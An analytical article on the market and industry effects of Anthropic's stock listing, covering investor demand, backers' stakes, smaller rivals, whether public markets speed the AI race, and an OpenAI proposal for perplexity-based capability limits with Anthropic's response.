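Demand for Anthropic's shares makes a shortage of investor money look less likely. Even if investors ordered three times as much stock as they wanted, they still wanted about twice as much as Anthropic sold. Some of the money they couldn't spend on Anthropic's shares could go to OpenAI. Altman said it was good that more investors wanted to own AI companies.

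However, the supply of shares will grow before OpenAI lists, because employees and early investors in SpaceX and Anthropic can sell far more stock as their lock-ups end. OpenAI will have to compete with those sales as well. Its growth will probably matter more than listing after the other two, since a company that misses its own revenue target by nearly 20% would have trouble selling stock at a high price in any year.

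### The owners, suppliers and smaller rivals

Google competes with Anthropic but profits from its success. From the offer price to the 3 December close, Google's stake gained about $67 billion and Amazon's gained about $74 billion, not counting the notes Amazon has yet to convert. Anthropic is also a customer of both companies, and the listing gave it more cash to pay its bills.

Some of Anthropic's backers also own part of OpenAI. Microsoft has invested in at least four of OpenAI's funding rounds, and Amazon and Nvidia joined its March round. If customers move from ChatGPT to Claude, these companies lose on one investment and gain on the other, and probably sell computing equipment or capacity either way. A general fall in AI spending would hurt them much more.

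The IPO made Anthropic more likely to be able to pay for the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX. But it also gave Anthropic more money to secure long-term capacity elsewhere and end the SpaceX contracts early. SpaceX would then lose a customer that it had helped to compete with SpaceX's own models.

The listing's most direct effect on smaller developers so far is the six-month restriction on Anthropic's bankers, which covers work for Cursor, Hugging Face and China's DeepSeek. It affects only companies that want to hire those bankers before late May. The larger problem for small companies is that Anthropic can now outspend them even more easily on chips and staff. Lenders had already become reluctant to finance smaller AI data-center companies in October, before the listing.

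### Do public markets speed up the race?

One argument is that the listing pushes AI companies to move faster. Anthropic can now order more computing capacity to train larger models and run more experiments, so OpenAI needs to raise more money to keep up. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so shareholders will see the effect of a delayed model within months. They can't vote the founders out, but they can sell, which reduces the value of employees' stock and makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling more shares.

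Altman's reason for staying private is a version of this argument. He said in November that listing has "real downsides" in a volatile period when the company faces big decisions about safety. But private ownership hasn't freed OpenAI from commercial pressure. It has private investors to satisfy and more than $665 billion of commitments, and missing its revenue targets added to the pressure before a possible listing, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). A company preparing for an IPO needs to show growth, as a listed one does. Anthropic was also private during the acceleration in its research that METR measured.

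The opposite argument is that disclosure and liability make a company more careful. Without the IPO, the public might have learned later, or in less detail, that Anthropic had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Shareholders can also sue a listed company that describes its safeguards falsely, which gives its lawyers a reason to question the people who run those safeguards.

So far, the evidence is stronger for the first argument. Anthropic already has the money and a plan to spend it on computing. Outsiders have learned more about the danger from disclosure, but Anthropic has not said that it slowed any research as a result. A better test will come when Anthropic has to choose between delaying an important model and reporting a poor quarter.

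### The proposal to limit capabilities

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's debut, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

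They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and improving to one in four lowers it to 4. A limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a company whose model fell below it would have to prove its safeguards first.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company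 at the limit could keep making its models more powerful.

That is a serious objection to using perplexity as the only measure, but not to limits in general. Anthropic has said that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and the proposal is an invitation to start one. If Anthropic rejects perplexity, it should be able to suggest a better measure.

The IPO probably did not prompt the proposal for a shared limit. On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models, and Altman suggested that the leading companies might be close to a pact, Ma reported. Commercial motives are possible, since a limit could help OpenAI while its sales are stalled, but it would also restrict OpenAI's own models.

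The listing could matter more if the companies reach an agreement. Anthropic would have to tell its shareholders about any limit likely to reduce its revenue substantially, and they could sue if it misled them. OpenAI would have no such duty to the public while it remained private. Anthropic's shares rose sharply in the first few days, so investors did not seem worried about lost revenue, although buying by index funds may have hidden some concern.
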